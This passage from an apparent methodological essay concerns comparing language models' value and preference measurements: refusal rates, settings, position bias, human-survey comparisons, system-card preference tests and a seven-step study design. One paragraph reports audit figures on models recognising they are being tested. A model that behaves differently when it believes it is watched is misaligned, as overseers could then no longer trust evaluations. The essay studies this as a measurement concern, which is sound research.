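| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
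| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.1% | 0.3% | 8.6% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.3% | 18.4% | 14.7% | 0.1% |
| Hermes 3 70B | 37.1% | 1.3% | 54.3% | 32.4% |

The last column overlaps with the others, because a reply can be cut off and still contain an answer. The other four models gave usable answers at least 98.5% of the time.

Suppose Claude accepted an outcome in 60% of its usable answers. If all its missing answers would have been rejections, its true rate would be 0.633 × 0.60 = 38%. If they would all have been acceptances, the rate would be 75%. For GPT, a rate of 60% would be exact. These assumptions are extreme, but a researcher can't say which model accepts the outcome more often without assuming something about the missing answers.

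Refusals also depend on the protocol. Models gave usable answers 71.9% of the time when Hung asked for exchange rates and 92.3% on the ramp described in words. Claude's scorable answers to the exchange-rate questions were all exactly zero. The zeros could mean indifference or could be a way of declining to trade one outcome for another, but in either case they left no differences between outcomes to analyse.

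Hung's main analysis excluded Claude, Hermes and Llama because they had missing scores, although Llama lacked only a few of its 375 scores. The main results describe the five models that answered nearly everything, and exclude the one most inclined to refuse. They also include Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave zero as its answer to 96% of the exchange-rate questions. Standardisation then rescales its few nonzero answers into a full profile. A mixed-effects model can handle incomplete data and could have kept Llama, but using one would still mean assuming that the missing scores resemble the observed ones in known ways.

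Dropping the questions that some models refuse gives every model the same test, but also changes what the test covers. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked ten recent models questions from the European Social Survey, 20 times each. Refusal rates ranged from 0.8% for Mistral's large model to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. They excluded eight questions that at least one model never answered, most of them about controversial topics or specific institutions.

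Dropping the questions made little difference to the ranking in this case. The models' average agreement with the survey's respondents, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by at most 0.03, and the six highest-scoring models stayed in the same order. Dropping the questions would have been riskier in a study about the controversial topics themselves.

### Equal settings, unequal conditions

Giving every model the same settings does not always treat them equally. Hung let all eight models reason before answering because Gemini returned an error whenever he switched reasoning off. A shared limit on reply length then cut off nearly a third of Hermes's answers but almost none of the others'.

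Models run under different settings may also get different instructions. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) required models without reasoning to reply with only "A" or "B", but required models with reasoning to think the question through and then finish with "Answer: A" or "Answer: B". Any difference between the two groups could come from the reasoning or from the instructions. If a model supports both settings, researchers can run it under each and see how much its score changes before comparing it with other models.

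Putting many questions in one conversation can also affect models unequally. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites evidence that models' answers become up to 1.2 standard deviations more socially desirable as they answer more items, and that the effect is stronger in more capable models.

Position bias can also give two models with the same preference different scores, even after counterbalancing, because averaging across orders shrinks the measured preference more in the model with the stronger bias.

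Models may also differ in how often they treat a prompt as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) discusses figures Anthropic published for its own models. In automated safety audits, investigators using the models' internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The audits were not preference tests, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how the awareness changed behaviour. But if it does affect answers about values, models given the same prompt may answer differently partly because some treat it as a test more often.

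### Comparisons with people

Comparing a model with a human population raises another problem, because researchers designed and checked the questions for people. A model's results can look human only because of how the test is scored. Sühr and colleagues note that people's average scores on one personality test lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale. If a test has equal numbers of forward-scored and reverse-scored items, a model that gives the same answer to every item will score exactly 3, close to the human average, without responding to the content.

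Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested a common way of comparing models with countries. They gave 12 models ten survey questions on subjects such as religion, trust and abortion, and placed the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which they drew using data from 88 countries. The map's axes run from survival to self-expression and from traditional to secular values.

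The models received instructions to answer as human beings, written in three tones (standard, friendly and combative) with ten wordings of each. Changing the tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, about the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the standard tone, but moved Qwen 2.5 3B by only 0.11. Because the tone affected the models unequally, using the same tone for all of them would not make their positions comparable.

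For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad also calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

(σ_seed + σ_prompt)/σ_culture.

The ratio's numerator is the standard deviation of the answers across repeated draws plus the standard deviation across the 30 versions of the prompt. Its denominator is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%).

Despite its name, σ_culture measures differences between models, not between countries. If all 12 models gave nearly the same answer to a question, the ratio could be high even if each answer was steady and countries differed widely. The 42% is therefore evidence about how well models can be told apart with a single prompt, but little evidence about how close a model is to any country. Adding the two standard deviations is also cautious, because independent sources of noise would combine to less than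 their sum. With 0.6 for each and a signal of 1, the sum is 1.2, while independent noise would come to only √(0.36 + 0.36) = 0.85.

Two models had no position on the map because they refused some questions in every version. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer whether homosexuality or abortion is justifiable, and AceGPT 7B, a model trained for Arabic, refused to answer about national pride. These questions strongly separate cultures on the map, so refusals remove the most informative part of the test. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make the measurement worse. The researchers first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT had refused the survey's wording. When they returned to asking how important God is, the question's median ratio fell from 1.45 to 0.95.

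Earlier studies had placed OpenAI's models in the self-expression half of the map, and all ten models with a position were also there under the standard tone. The evidence supports a general lean toward self-expression when models answer these questions in English, but not a claim that one model resembles a particular country.

The human scores may not be fully comparable either. Wightman and colleagues cite research suggesting that value scores from the World Values Survey, a common source for such comparisons, do not mean the same thing in all countries. There is better evidence of comparability across countries for the short value questionnaire in the European Social Survey. A model could therefore seem closer to one country than another partly because people in the two countries interpret the questions differently.

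### Preference tests in system cards

Some *system cards*, the reports developers publish on how they tested a new model, now include several kinds of preference test. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview covers automated interviews, longer interviews by people, measurements of emotion-related internal activity, choices between tasks, and trade-offs between the model's own welfare and the values it was trained to have. According to *Task Preferences*, an online summary, the task test compared 3,600 artificial tasks in pairs. Mythos Preview's choices correlated more strongly with task difficulty than those of any other model in the comparison.

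Some tests vary how a question is asked. Trhlik and colleagues note that preferences in the same card shifted substantially depending on who asked and how, although only for one family of models in a narrow setting. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model, unlike earlier ones, showed no aversion to tasks presented coldly or contemptuously. A test with only polite requests would have missed that difference.

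On the trade-off questions in the cards, Sonnet 5 was more willing than earlier models to give up some helpfulness for changes that favoured its welfare, while Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 was somewhat more willing than its predecessors to put helpfulness to the user first. Both results come from one kind of question. Before concluding that Mythos 5 cares less about its own circumstances, a researcher would want to see the same difference in interviews and in choices between tasks, with the same versions of each test for both models.

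### Designing a comparison

A study that compares two or more models can guard against these problems in seven steps:

1. **Define the claim.** "P ranks privacy above truthfulness more often than Q when it has to choose" is a claim about one format. "P values privacy more than Q" covers many, and needs evidence from many.
2. **Sample protocols from different families.** Forced choices, ratings, thresholds and free text test the claim better than four wordings of the same forced choice. If the claim is about ordinary use, the sample should also include several deployment contexts.
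3. **Counterbalance.** Each model should see the options in both orders, and questionnaires should have equal numbers of forward and reverse items. Researchers should estimate the bias for each model, not just for the group.
4. **Allow neutral answers and report them.** Because models use them at very different rates, the report should give each model's rate, with "equal" and "depends" counted separately.
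5. **Report missing answers.** A table should show refusals, malformed replies and cut-off replies for every model under every protocol, and the extremes that the missing answers would allow.
6. **Estimate the interaction.** This requires repeating each protocol, so that random error can be separated from real differences in how models respond to it.
7. **Limit the claim to what survives.** If the order of the models changes with the protocol, the report should give the order under each one.

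For the sixth step, the number of protocols matters more than the number of answers. Suppose a researcher adds two protocols to the example of P and Q, also scored from 0 to 1. P's lead over Q is now 0.10 with forced choice, −0.10 with ratings, 0.08 with the third protocol and 0.06 with the fourth. The average lead is 0.035 and its standard deviation across protocols is 0.091. With four protocols, the 95% interval is

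0.035 ± 3.18 × 0.091/√4,

or −0.11 to 0.18. The researcher can't say which model would lead on average across similar protocols, even with a million answers to each. If the leads had been 0.10, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.06, the interval would have been 0.04 to 0.11, and the claim that P scores higher would have been reasonable. The calculation treats the four as a random sample of the protocols that matter, which is another reason to choose them from different families.

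If the protocols produce different units and researchers standardise the scores, as Hung did, they can compare the models' priorities but cannot tell whether one model scores higher overall.

### When one protocol is enough

A single protocol is enough to compare models if it matches the way people will use them. Suppose a newspaper wants a model to choose which of two stories to put at the top of its website. The editors can test the candidate models on pairs of past stories, with the same instructions, reasoning settings and option order as on the live site. If one model always favours the first story in the list, it will do the same on the live site, so correcting for this would make the test less accurate. The editors don't need to know which model values local news more in general, and this test would not show them.

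A single protocol can also show that an update changed a model's behaviour, if a developer runs the same test before and after and the score changes by more than it varies between repeated runs. The change might be in the model's values, its position bias or its willingness to answer, and the developer needs a second protocol to find out which.
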